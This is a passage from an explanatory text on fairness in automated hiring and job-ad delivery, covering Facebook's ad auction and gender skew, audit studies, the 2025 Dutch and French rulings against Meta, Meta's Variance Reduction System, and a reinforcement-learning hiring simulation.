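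The models seem to have responded mainly to the description of the bonus in the instructions, because the message after each round still reported only the 1 or 0 points for the hire. This is encouraging for employers, since changing the stated objective took a few sentences and no retraining. But the result also depends on the employer describing the right objective.

### When the groups differ

In the main game, models can earn the diversity bonus without making worse hires only because all the applicants are equally good. Wu and colleagues also ran a version without the bonus, in which each village had a 90% chance of success at one type of job and chances of 85%, 80% and 75% at the others. Always choosing the best village for the job would earn 36 points on average, and choosing at random would earn 33. After 40 rounds, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which village was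 most likely to succeed at each type of job. The models named the right one 26.3% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

The researchers take this as evidence that the models explore too little, but 40 rounds are very few for the task. A player who tried every village equally often would see only two or three results per village for each type of job, and picking the village with the best record would then be right only about a third of the time. The 80-round version is a fairer test, because the same player would be right about 39% of the time, while the models reached only 26.2%.

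A player that knew the true success rates and wanted to maximise good hires plus the diversity bonus would, for each type of job, hire three people from each of the two strongest villages and two from each of the others. It would make 33.4 good hires on average, compared with 36 if it ignored the bonus, and only slightly more than a lottery would make. The bonus would probably have reduced the number of good hires much less for GPT-4o and Gemini, which could not identify the best village.

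In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues secretly made each village suited to one type of job. The diversity bonus then lowered the models' success rate because it penalised correct matches. They conclude that the bonus is limited as a general remedy, since an employer would have to know whether the groups really differ before deciding to use it. Once a model has stopped trying a group, its own hiring records are poor evidence of such differences.

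## Job adverts delivered by cost and predicted clicks

In Wu and colleagues' hiring game, every village had an applicant for every job. Real applicants first have to learn that a job exists, and may do so from an advert on a platform such as Facebook. The employer chooses a target audience, such as all adults in North Carolina, and the platform then decides who in that audience sees the advert, a step called ad delivery. This step can leave an employer with mostly male applicants even if the employer targeted men and women alike.

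### The advert auction

Each time a user's page has room for an advert, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. Facebook gives the space to the advert with the highest "total value", which depends on more than the bid. Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?*, a vendor's guide for advertisers, writes the formula as

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

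The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a result, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely the user is to produce that result. If the bid is $1 per click and the chance of a click is 2%, showing the advert once is worth 2 cents. Meta's *Bidding overview* similarly describes an "effective bid" that accounts for the bid and the probability of the result. The quality score reflects how interesting or useful the platform expects the user to find the advert. Outsiders can't see exactly how Facebook calculates any of these numbers.

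Nothing in the formula refers to gender or fair access to jobs. Predicting clicks resembles supervised learning, with "clicked" as the target label. But the platform gets click data only from the people it showed the advert to, which is another case of selective labels.

### How a neutral advert reaches more men

In an invented example, an employer bids $1 per click for a job advert with a quality score worth half a cent. The platform has 1,000 chances to show it to men and 1,000 to show it to women. At first it predicts a 2% click rate for everyone, so the advert's total value is 2.5 cents. The best rival advert is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 4 cents. The job advert therefore wins 2.5/4, or 62.5%, of the auctions for each gender.

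Shops then bid more for women's attention, and the strongest competing advert in auctions to reach women can be worth anything up to 5 cents. The job advert wins only half of those auctions, even though the employer and the platform treat men and women identically. The table also shows what happens when the platform's predictions differ by gender.

| | Best rival worth up to, men / women | Predicted click rate, men / women | Times shown, men / women | Men's share |
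|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4¢ / 4¢ | 2% / 2% | 625 / 625 | 50% |
| Shops bid more for women | 4¢ / 5¢ | 2% / 2% | 625 / 500 | 56% |
| Shops bid more, but women click more | 4¢ / 5¢ | 2% / 2.5% | 625 / 600 | 51% |
| Platform expects fewer clicks from women | 4¢ / 4¢ | 2% / 1% | 625 / 375 | 63% |

In the third row, women are more interested in the job than men but see the advert slightly less often. In the last row, rivals' bids do not contribute to the gap.

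The auction can also amplify a real difference in interest. Suppose the predictions in the last row are correct. If the platform showed the advert to equal numbers of men and women, men would click on it twice as often as women. Under the auction, the employer can expect 12.5 clicks from men and 3.75 from women, a ratio of more than three to one.

### A careers advert in 191 countries

The best-known evidence for the price mechanism comes from *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019). The researchers worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), which ran the same Facebook advert in 191 countries. The advert read "Information about STEM careers" and targeted everyone over 18. The website initially bid up to 20 cents per click, then raised its bid in 29 countries to at most 60 cents.

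Facebook showed the advert 28% more often to men than to women, about 2.53 million times compared with 1.98 million. The gap was 15% among people aged 18 to 24 and 38% among those aged 25 to 44. Yet women who saw the advert were more likely to click on it than men, at a rate of 0.167% compared with 0.131%.

Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether women were harder to find on Facebook, but women were more active users than men. The number of women reached also did not depend significantly on a country's wealth or on World Bank measures of women's education, employment and equality. When the researchers counted showings instead of people reached, however, the gap between men and women was wider in countries where more women worked and narrower in those where more girls went to secondary school.

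The remaining explanation was cost. Facebook's recommended bids to advertisers averaged 45 cents, and were on average about 5 cents higher for reaching women than for reaching men. For women aged 25 to 44, the premium was 10 to 12 cents. Data from an online retailer suggested a reason other advertisers might pay this premium, as women who clicked on the retailer's adverts were more likely than men to put something in their shopping basket. The STEM website paid 12 cents per click for both men and women. This is compatible with the cost explanation, since a website that bids the same for everyone would lose the expensive auctions and pay similar prices in those it won.

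Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on other advertisers' bids "suggestive rather than conclusive", and the click rates do not fully rule out another explanation. Facebook may have underestimated women's interest in the advert, regardless of what they did once they saw it. It may also have shown the advert only to the women it considered most likely to click, in which case their click rate would overstate the interest of women in general.

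Smaller tests in the United States found gaps in the same direction on other platforms. Google's display network showed a similar advert to men 42% more often than to women, and Twitter showed it to men 27% more often. On Instagram, men saw it six times as often as women. Men on Instagram were also more likely to click, and a click from a woman cost $1.74 compared with $0.95 for a man, so price and predicted response may both have contributed to the gap.

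The obvious remedy is to run separate campaigns for men and women, each with its own budget. When the researchers tried this, Facebook rejected the adverts because its anti-discrimination rules forbade employers to target one gender. The rules that stopped employers from excluding women also stopped an advertiser from correcting women's under-representation.

### Changing only the budget

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested the effect of price by running identical Facebook adverts, targeted at the same audience, with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The users shown the adverts were more than 55% male at very low budgets and less than 45% male at high ones. Only the budget changed, so the advert's content can't explain the difference. The result fits the idea that an advertiser with a small budget loses the auctions for users whom other advertisers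 value highly. It is stronger evidence for the price mechanism than the recommended bids in the STEM study.

### Predictions from an invisible picture

The same researchers then kept the budget constant and changed the content. An advert for bodybuilding went to an audience that was more than 75% male, and one for cosmetics to an audience that was more than 90% female. The picture affected the gender balance far more than the headline or text did. When they swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the gender balance of the audiences reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

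This suggested that Facebook was classifying the pictures itself instead of waiting to see who clicked. To check, Ali and colleagues made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but the image data remained in the file. In a test on all American users, adverts with stereotypically masculine pictures reached audiences that were about 58% male, compared with about 44% for feminine pictures. Hiding the pictures made no detectable difference. Since users couldn't respond to pictures they couldn't see, the gap must have come from automated predictions.

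Real job adverts showed the same pattern. The researchers advertised eleven occupations, using five pictures for each. The audience was over 90% male for lumber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. All the adverts ran at the same time with the same budget and target audience, so they faced the same competition. Rivals' bids might make every advert's audience more male, but they don't explain why lumber adverts were shown mostly to men and cashier adverts mostly to women.

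### Similar jobs at different companies

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised pairs of real vacancies that required similar qualifications, at companies or in industries where the share of women differed. A platform could explain the results for lumberjacks and cashiers by saying that the jobs need different qualifications, which men and women don't have in equal measure. They chose vacancies with similar requirements to remove this explanation.

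| Job | More male employer | More female employer |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% women) | Instacart (over 50%) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (14–19%) | Netflix (35%) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) |

If a platform considers only qualifications, both adverts in a pair should reach about the same share of women. The researchers ran each pair at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and repeated the test on three audiences. They then calculated

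*Z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the women's shares of the two audiences, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the audiences' sizes, and *s* is the women's share of both audiences combined. They counted a gap as statistically significant if *Z* was above 1.96, which chance alone would seldom produce.

On Facebook, the gap was significant in all nine tests, and the employer with more women always had the more female audience. On LinkedIn, the gap was significant in only one of nine tests, and only barely. In one LinkedIn test, women made up 233 of the 474 people known to have seen the Domino's advert (49%) and 232 of 426 for Instacart (54%), giving a *Z* of 1.6. A test this small could not have detected a gap of less than about 6.5 percentage points. Imana and colleagues also had to infer gender on LinkedIn from each viewer's county, which LinkedIn withheld for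 roughly a third or more of viewers. Their results show that LinkedIn's delivery was less skewed than Facebook's, but they don't rule out skew on LinkedIn.

In the main tests, the researchers told Facebook to find people likely to take an action such as applying, which is what an employer would normally want. They then asked Facebook to show the adverts to as many people as possible instead. The gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three tests for each kind of job. An employer's choice of objective can therefore make the skew worse, but some of the skew comes from the platform's own choices.

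### Do the adverts follow people's interests?

Facebook says its goal is to show people relevant adverts. For music, this is quite a convincing defence of differences in who sees an advert. Ali and colleagues found that an advert for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, while one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13% white, and they accept that this may be the system working as intended. A similar argument could be made for jobs, since women may be more interested in delivering groceries than pizza even if they are equally qualified for both.

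The paired adverts can't rule this out, because Imana and colleagues controlled for qualifications but had no data on users' interests. Their answer is mainly legal. American employment law allows an employer to prefer one group where the job genuinely requires it, but a group's greater tendency to click is not a job qualification. It is unsettled how far the law applies to platforms, and whether they can claim the immunity that American internet companies have for material supplied by others.

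The defence that adverts follow users' interests also doesn't cover skew caused by price. If shops outbid an employer to advertise to women, women miss the job advert however much they would have liked the job. Even when the platform correctly predicts women's average interest, it can withhold an advert for a lumber job from a woman who wants one, and she has no way of knowing the advert existed.

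### The Dutch and French decisions

In Europe, two equality bodies ruled against Meta, Facebook's owner, in 2025. Both rulings followed complaints involving the campaign group Global Witness, which had placed real job adverts on Facebook without targeting either gender. In its British test, 96% of the people who saw an advert for mechanics were men, and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* describes further tests from 2022 and 2023 in several countries, including France and the Netherlands. Men made up 90.9% of the audience for typically male jobs, and women 78.6% of the audience for typically female ones.

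These tests compared different occupations, so they did not control for qualifications. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights nevertheless decided on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had engaged in prohibited indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts one gender at a particular disadvantage. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, the Institute held that the tests established a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The complainants therefore did not have to show whether price or prediction had caused the gap.

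The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take measures to neutralise it, though the Institute's opinions are not legally binding. Meta had already built a corrective system for American housing adverts under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department. In the Dutch case, MediaLaws reports, Meta acknowledged that its algorithm could use gender data but did not disprove that this could promote stereotyping.

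On 10 October 2025, France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, similarly found that Facebook's system treats users differently because of their gender, and that this amounts to indirect discrimination (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). According to the fuller version of the story on NDTV, the watchdog recommended that Meta make its delivery of job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report on its measures. Meta said that it disagreed with the decision and was assessing its options.

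## Meta's ad controller rewarded for demographic balance

In the United States, Meta uses a reinforcement learning system called the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to adjust an advert's bids in the auction so that the people who see it better match the people the advertiser asked to reach. The system's reward is based on the balance between demographic groups.

The system came out of a housing lawsuit. In June 2022, the US Justice Department alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide who received housing adverts, in breach of the Fair Housing Act. The two sides announced a settlement the same day. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed, and agreed to build the system. Meta launched it for housing adverts in January 2023. *An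 Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that Meta extended it to US employment and credit adverts that October, which the settlement did not require.

### Eligible ratio, delivery ratio and "variance"

An impression is one showing of an advert to one user. A group's delivery ratio is its share of an advert's impressions. Meta compares this with a benchmark called the eligible ratio, which is the group's share of the impressions of all adverts shown in the past 30 days to users who fit the advertiser's targeting.

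Heavy users therefore count for more. Suppose an employer's target audience contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and over the past month each woman saw 600 adverts and each man saw 400. The eligible ratio for women is 60%, even though they make up half the audience.

Meta calls the distance between the two sets of ratios "variance", although it is not the variance that statisticians use. It is half the sum of the absolute gaps:

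variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If women receive 45% of the job advert's impressions and men 55%, the variance is ½ × (|0.60 − 0.45| + |0.40 − 0.55|), or 15%. Moving 15% of all impressions from men to women would reduce the variance to zero. The calculation for race works the same way with four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other.

Because Meta measures gender and race separately, the system can miss unfairness to groups defined by both. Suppose an audience is split equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, all equally active. If half the impressions go to Black women and half to white men, both variances are zero, yet no Black man or white woman sees the advert. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, criticises the system for not protecting against this kind of discrimination.

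Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed technical account in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. They relate the goal to two standard fairness metrics. A variance of zero resembles equal opportunity if fitting the advertiser's targeting counts as being qualified to see the advert, and demographic parity if the targeting is only a rough guess at who might be interested.

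### What the controller sees and does

Each time a housing advert enters an auction, the controller receives a user embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how the user has behaved on Meta's platforms. It also receives the direction of the advert's current gap, such as whether women have received less than their share so far, but not its size.

It then either raises the advert's bid or leaves it alone. Timmaraju and colleagues write the advert's score in the auction as

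total bid = advertiser bid × VRS multiplier + quality bid

The controller either leaves the bid unchanged, with a multiplier of 1, or raises it by a fixed multiplier that would lift a housing advert to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. The engineers also tried a version that cuts the bid instead of leaving it unchanged, usually by enough to send the advert to the bottom. In a two-week live test, this version reduced the proportion of housing adverts with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race. Without the cuts, the reductions were 54% and 30%.

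Meta uses individuals' gender and race only to measure the gaps, and does not give either to the controller. Users state their own gender, but Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, using American census statistics. It also adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out one person's group from the totals. The noise matters less as impressions accumulate, but early in a campaign it could reverse the apparent direction of a small gap. The controller would then favour the wrong group until the next measurement.

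The controller can shift an advert towards women without being given individual users' gender, because the embeddings correlate with gender. Meta's white paper on the system, *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), acknowledges that some correlation is likely. The controller uses this correlation to correct a gap in who sees an advert, whereas Amazon's résumé models could have used similar correlations to keep penalising women after engineers removed the obvious words.

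Engineers trained separate controllers for gender and race. Each controller's decision counts as a vote, and the bid rises only if both votes are for an increase. Suppose an advert has reached too few women and too few Black users. If the controllers predict correctly, the bid rises for a Black woman but not for a white woman or a Black man, because their votes are split.

### Learning from old auctions

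Meta trained the controllers offline, in a simulator that replayed records of real auctions. The simulator raised bids at random, and the controllers learned from the results. After training, their policy stays fixed, and only its inputs change as an advert runs.

To protect privacy, the system updates its counts only after a batch of impressions, which the engineers call an episode, so the reward arrives once per episode. Within an episode, an impression to an under-served group should count as +1 and one to an over-served group as −1, but the controller receives only the total. Before any noise, an episode of 60 impressions with a reward of 20 must contain 40 impressions to under-served groups and 20 to over-served groups, but the reward doesn't identify which impressions were which.

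A neural network therefore predicts a value for each impression, and training adjusts the network until its predictions for each episode add up to roughly the observed reward. Over many episodes with different mixes of users, the network can learn which kinds of user tend to raise an episode's reward. The controller raises the bid whenever the predicted value is positive.

Timmaraju and colleagues model the task as a Markov decision process, but they note that the controller's choices do not affect which user comes next and that the measured gap stays the same until the episode ends. The controller therefore does best by choosing the action with the highest immediate reward, as in a contextual bandit.

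### Forty impressions to one woman

For gender, the reward for an episode is

reward = impressions gained by the under-served group − impressions gained by the over-served group

Suppose the eligible ratio for women is 50%, and an advert's first 100 impressions went to 40 different women and 60 different men. Women are under-served and the variance is 10%. The table shows what could happen in the next 60 impressions. Apart from the woman who sees the advert 40 times, everyone sees it once.

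| Next 60 impressions | Reward | Variance afterwards | Total reached, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 women and 20 men | 20 | 0% | 80 / 80 |
| One woman 40 times, and 20 men | 20 | 0% | 41 / 80 |
| 30 women and 30 men | 0 | 6% | 70 / 90 |
| 60 women | 60 | 12.5% | 100 / 60 |

The first two outcomes earn the same reward and bring the variance to zero, but in the second the advert has reached about half as many women as men. If the one woman saw the advert 41 times and only 19 men saw it, the reward would be 22, higher than for reaching 40 new women. If the aim is for as many women as men to hear about the job, this is the kind of reversal that makes a proxy hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

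The reward neither directly favours nor penalises showing an advert to the same person again, and the controller has no separate control for repetition. How often it happens therefore depends on who is online and how little it costs to show them adverts.

The reward also does not always match the change in the variance it is supposed to reduce. In the third row, the variance falls but the controller receives no reward. In the last row, it receives the maximum reward even though the variance rises, because women are now over-served. At the next measurement, the gap would be reversed and the controller would start favouring men. Such overshooting matters less as an advert accumulates impressions, because each new batch changes the overall shares less.

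Finally, the reward omits cost. An episode contains a fixed number of impressions, and the reward depends only on how they are divided among the groups, so it is the same whether the advertiser paid $1 or $2 for them.

### The settlement's targets

In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on compliance targets for housing adverts. The targets set a minimum coverage, the percentage of adverts whose variance is at most 10%, or at most 5%, over a four-month period. Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed Meta's compliance, gives these results in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions between January and April 2024.

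| | Required coverage | Achieved coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Gender, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for adverts with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse calculated the same coverage figures as Meta, but from totals that Meta supplied. It had no individual records from the period, so it checked Meta's method on artificial data. In that check, coverage was sensitive to the minimum confidence Meta required before using an estimate of someone's race, but Guidehouse considered Meta's 50% threshold reasonable.

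The best independent evidence comes from Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They point out that the reviewer, which Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, received no information about what advertisers paid. They also criticise the targets for counting impressions and recommend instead measuring reach, the number of different people who see an advert.

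Another weakness is that coverage counts every advert equally, regardless of its size. The 81% target allows Meta to leave 19% of housing adverts above the 10% threshold for race, and the settlement doesn't prevent those from being the largest. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using 32,867 political adverts that ran in the United States in 2024, because Meta publishes size data for political adverts. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of the 1.3 billion impressions. The system could therefore meet the target while correcting adverts that made up only about a fifth of all impressions.

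Housing adverts may be less concentrated than political ones, and Imana and colleagues do not allege that Meta exempts its largest advertisers. Meta expects the system to work better on large adverts because it has more chances to correct them. With batches of 15 impressions, the system gets 1,000 episodes from an advert with 15,000 impressions and 10 from one with 150. Guidehouse's figures are consistent with this, as coverage was slightly higher for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions than for all adverts with at least 300. But an advert with 1,001 impressions and one with a million fall into the same category. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for small and large adverts, which would close the loophole.

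### The same advert with and without the system

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running identical adverts in pairs. They labelled one copy as a housing advert, which activates the system, and left the other unlabelled. Meta rejects housing adverts without the label, so they instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected Facebook to show the hair advert mostly to Black women and the golf advert mostly to white men.

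Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average. It targeted a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The researchers tested each of the six adverts on three audiences for gender and three for race, which made 36 pairs.

The system reduced racial skew. The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5%. The results for gender are less informative, because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

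These figures depend on an estimated benchmark. Only Meta knows the eligible ratios, so the researchers used the average delivery ratios of the adverts that ran with the system on, which were 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% male and 55% female. This is somewhat circular, since adverts tend to be close to their own average. But the researchers also estimated how many people from each group on their lists Meta had matched to real accounts. The matched audiences were 43% Black and 45% male. This is almost the same as the benchmark, so the result for race is much more convincing.

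The two copies in each pair went to different audiences so that they would not bid against each other. They may therefore have faced different competition from other advertisers, which makes any single pair less reliable than the overall pattern.

### Who pays for the balance

The adverts with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached. Both figures largely reflect the same effect, since every copy had the same budget.

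Some loss of reach is expected when one group costs more to reach than another. Suppose an employer has $20 to spend, and reaching a man costs 1 cent while reaching a woman costs 2 cents.

| | Men reached | Women reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | 1,200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Equal numbers at the same prices | 667 | 667 | 1,333 |
| Equal numbers, but women now cost 5 cents | 333 | 333 | 667 |
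| Half the budget for each group at the original prices | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

In the second row, the advert reaches fewer people overall, but 267 more women see it. An employer who wants more women to apply might well accept this. In the third row, the price of reaching women has risen so much that fewer women see the advert than before. Fewer men see it too, although the audience is perfectly balanced. This levelling down would satisfy the settlement, which does not prohibit reducing the total audience.

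Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the six pairs that used the hair advert. Both groups shrank in all three comparisons by gender and in one of the three by race. In another comparison by race, one group lost heavily without a matching gain for the other. The researchers had chosen this advert because they expected a strong skew, so four out of six is not an estimate of how often levelling down happens across Facebook.

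Meta's white paper argues that changing the multiplier need not change what an advertiser pays, because the price also depends on rival adverts and on quality. This may be true of an individual auction, but costs rose on average in the paired tests. The voting rule may partly explain this. If the hair advert had reached too many women and too many Black users, white men would be the only group for whom both controllers favoured a higher bid. If the system then cut the bid for everyone else, the advert would compete less strongly for about three-quarters of its audience, including the people who were cheapest to reach.

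### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. Fairness therefore does not require the extra cost of Meta's system, at least at this scale.

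Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences. In the last row of the invented example, the advert reaches 500 women, more than under the ordinary auction but only half the number of men. An employer could spend more of the budget on reaching women, but would need to know how prices differ.

Employers can't currently split their budgets this way themselves because Meta doesn't let them target job adverts by gender. The same restriction prevented Lambrecht and Tucker from running separate STEM campaigns for men and women. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets on advertisers' behalf, using the demographic estimates it already makes for its own system. Covering age, disability or other characteristics as well would require many more campaigns. The advantage might shrink for larger advertisers, since a $5 campaign needs to win only a few cheap impressions in each group.

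### Adverts labelled as jobs

The settlement's targets apply only to housing. To see whether job and credit adverts received the same treatment, Imana and colleagues reran the hair advert under each label on three audiences.

| Label on the hair advert | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The adverts labelled as employment or credit had a variance of at least 13%, given the estimated benchmark of 42%. Meta may apply looser thresholds where it has no legal obligation, but it has published no targets for these categories, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system was working as intended.

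The evidence about job adverts comes from only one picture of a hair product, and the system may behave differently with real vacancies. The test also measured race, so it doesn't show whether the system has reduced the gender imbalance in job adverts. Imana and Korolova documented that imbalance in 2021, when Facebook showed adverts for similar jobs to different proportions of women.

### Meta's case for its design

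Meta designed the system to correct a gap whatever its cause. Rivals' bids, predicted clicks, a sudden rise in traffic and chance can all skew an audience, and Meta argues that it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The controller responds to the skew itself, so it can work without that information. This is an advantage over removing gender from the click predictions, which would not address the higher price of reaching women.

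Meta argues that the audience an employer selects is a reasonable benchmark because the company already restricts how employers choose it. They can't select by gender, age or postcode, and any area they target must have a radius of at least 15 miles. The US government agreed to this benchmark. Meta acknowledges that it ignores differences in interest. If women are less interested than men in a particular job, balancing that advert could push out adverts for jobs they would prefer. However, the white paper also recognises that some of those differences may result from past discrimination.

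Meta defends counting impressions by arguing that an advert is not the same as the opportunity it describes, since the platform seldom knows who applies or gets the job. This is a good reason not to treat a balanced audience as proof of equal opportunity, but a weaker one for counting impressions instead of people, because Meta already tells advertisers how many people their adverts reached.

Privacy also explains part of the design, since larger batches protect users better but give the controller fewer chances to correct a gap. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) lists adverts with few impressions, delays in measurement, and conflicts between balancing gender and balancing race among the system's main difficulties. Counting people instead of impressions would remove none of these difficulties and might add to them, because the system would have to track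 who had already seen each advert.

Meta also warns that if one platform makes advertising more restrictive, advertisers may move to another without such safeguards. The rise in costs that Imana and colleagues measured makes this concern more plausible, but it also strengthens their argument that Meta should bear part of the cost.

### After the settlement

In January 2023, the Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026, which has now passed. The court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, show no extension or early end of the agreement. Unless the court extended the agreement after that, Meta no longer has to meet the coverage targets or submit to outside review.

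It is unclear whether the system still runs. Meta's announcement of it, last updated in December 2023, includes no notice that the system has ended. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to Meta's help pages, shows that on 30 August 2026 the company was still telling advertisers how to choose a special category, the label that activated the system. But according to Meta's developer documentation, the label also prevents advertisers from selecting an audience by gender. Meta would therefore have a reason to keep the label even if it had switched the system off.

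For job adverts, the end of the settlement removes no targets, because Meta had only ever applied the system to them voluntarily.

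## A simulated hiring agent trained on fairness rewards

Meta's ad controller is rewarded only for demographic balance, while the rest of the auction handles clicks and cost. A hiring system would have to optimize for both good staff and fair treatment. In September 2025, Cimpean and colleagues published a simulation of a reinforcement learning agent that builds a team of employees and whose rewards can include fairness metrics as well as performance.

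### The applicants and the performance reward

Applicants arrive one at a time from a simulated population based on Belgian government statistics. The agent sees each person's gender, nationality, age, marital status, degrees, years of experience and languages, along with a summary of the current team's skills. It then hires or rejects the applicant. The target is a team of 100, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 decisions. Employees sometimes leave, so the agent has to replace their skills.

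Each applicant has a goodness score *G*, between −1 and 1, which estimates how much the person would add to the team's qualifications, experience and mix of languages. Anyone with a score of at least 0.5 counts as qualified. Apart from a little random noise, the rewards are

reward for hiring = *G* − 0.5

reward for rejecting = 0.5 − *G*

The agent receives a reward of 0.2 for hiring someone with a score of 0.7 and −0.2 for rejecting them. Because the two rewards are opposites, an agent that tossed a coin for every applicant would average zero. The highest total reward that Cimpean and colleagues obtained from an agent trained on performance alone was 46.5 per episode.

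### How a fairness metric becomes a reward

The program keeps a window of recent decisions, such as the last 500, and calculates the gap between groups within it. For demographic parity, the reward is

reward = −|share of men hired − share of women hired|

If the agent has hired 20% of the men in the window and 16% of the women, the reward is −0.04, and the maximum is 0. The equal opportunity reward works the same way but counts only qualified applicants.

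Two other rewards concern individuals. The individual fairness reward compares the agent's hiring probabilities for every pair of applicants in the window. The consistency reward compares each decision with the decisions about the five most similar applicants. Both measure similarity without using gender, nationality, age or marital status.

The length of the window affects the measured gap between groups. If a window contains only ten men, hiring one more of them raises the men's hiring rate by 10 percentage points. But a long window can hide unfairness. An agent could hire only men for 500 decisions and only women for the next 500, and the gap over all 1,000 could still be zero. Cimpean and colleagues tried windows of 100 to 1,000 decisions and found that longer ones gave more consistent fairness between groups.

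The usual way to combine such rewards is a weighted sum, for example performance plus ten times fairness. The employer must choose the weight before knowing what trade-off it will produce. Cimpean and colleagues instead train one neural network to represent many policies, keeping those that no other policy beats on every objective. The user picks a target total for each reward. After each decision, the program subtracts the rewards received so far from these targets, and the network chooses the next action to fit what remains.

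### Training on one reward at a time

The researchers first trained agents on a single reward and measured how they scored on the other rewards. The table shows averages over the five or six representative policies listed for each reward. Every figure is a shortfall from the maximum, added up over an episode, so lower is better.

| Trained on | Performance | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Individual fairness | Consistency |
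|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 3.4 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 125 | 87 |
| Demographic parity | 37.1 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 73 | 78 |
| Equal opportunity | 37.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 50 | 84 |
| Individual fairness | 35.9 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 34 | 64 |
| Consistency | 32.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 108 | 1 |

Agents trained only on performance already treated men and women almost equally. Over a full 1,000 decisions, a parity shortfall of 4.1 would be an average gap of 0.4 percentage points. Men and women in this population seem about equally qualified, so the group metrics were unlikely to conflict. When Cimpean and colleagues applied the same method to credit card fraud, where the rate of fraud differed between two continents, the group metrics diverged more. Because there was hardly any gender gap to correct, the hiring experiment is a weak test of whether a fairness reward can correct one.

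The table also shows that fairness between groups does not guarantee fairness between individuals, or vice versa. Training on individual fairness did not produce a smaller parity gap than training on performance. One of the five policies trained on parity had an individual fairness shortfall of 144, worse than that of any policy trained on performance.

A parity reward depends only on the groups' averages, while a rule that treats similar people alike can still favour one group. For example, if men had more years of experience on average, a rule under which the chance of being hired rose gradually with experience would hire more men.

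Even the two individual rewards conflicted. If an agent gives two similar people hiring probabilities of 55% and 95% and then hires both, its decisions are consistent, but the gap in probabilities counts as unequal treatment under the individual fairness reward.

### What fairness cost

Cimpean and colleagues then trained agents on performance together with one group fairness metric and one individual fairness metric. The best-performing policy for each combination fell 15 to 21 points short of the maximum of 46.5, while agents trained on performance alone fell 0 to 5 points short. These detailed results suggest that the loss of performance was larger than the minor one they describe.

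Most of this loss is probably not due to parity. When the researchers trained on only performance and demographic parity, the best-performing policy still lost 17 points and had a parity shortfall of 4.0. One agent trained only on performance lost almost nothing and had a parity shortfall of 1.1. So a policy that did well on both existed, but the combined training failed to find it. Learning many trade-offs in a single network may be harder than learning one policy.

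The choice an employer would face is clearer from two policies that came out of the same training, on performance, equal opportunity and consistency.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
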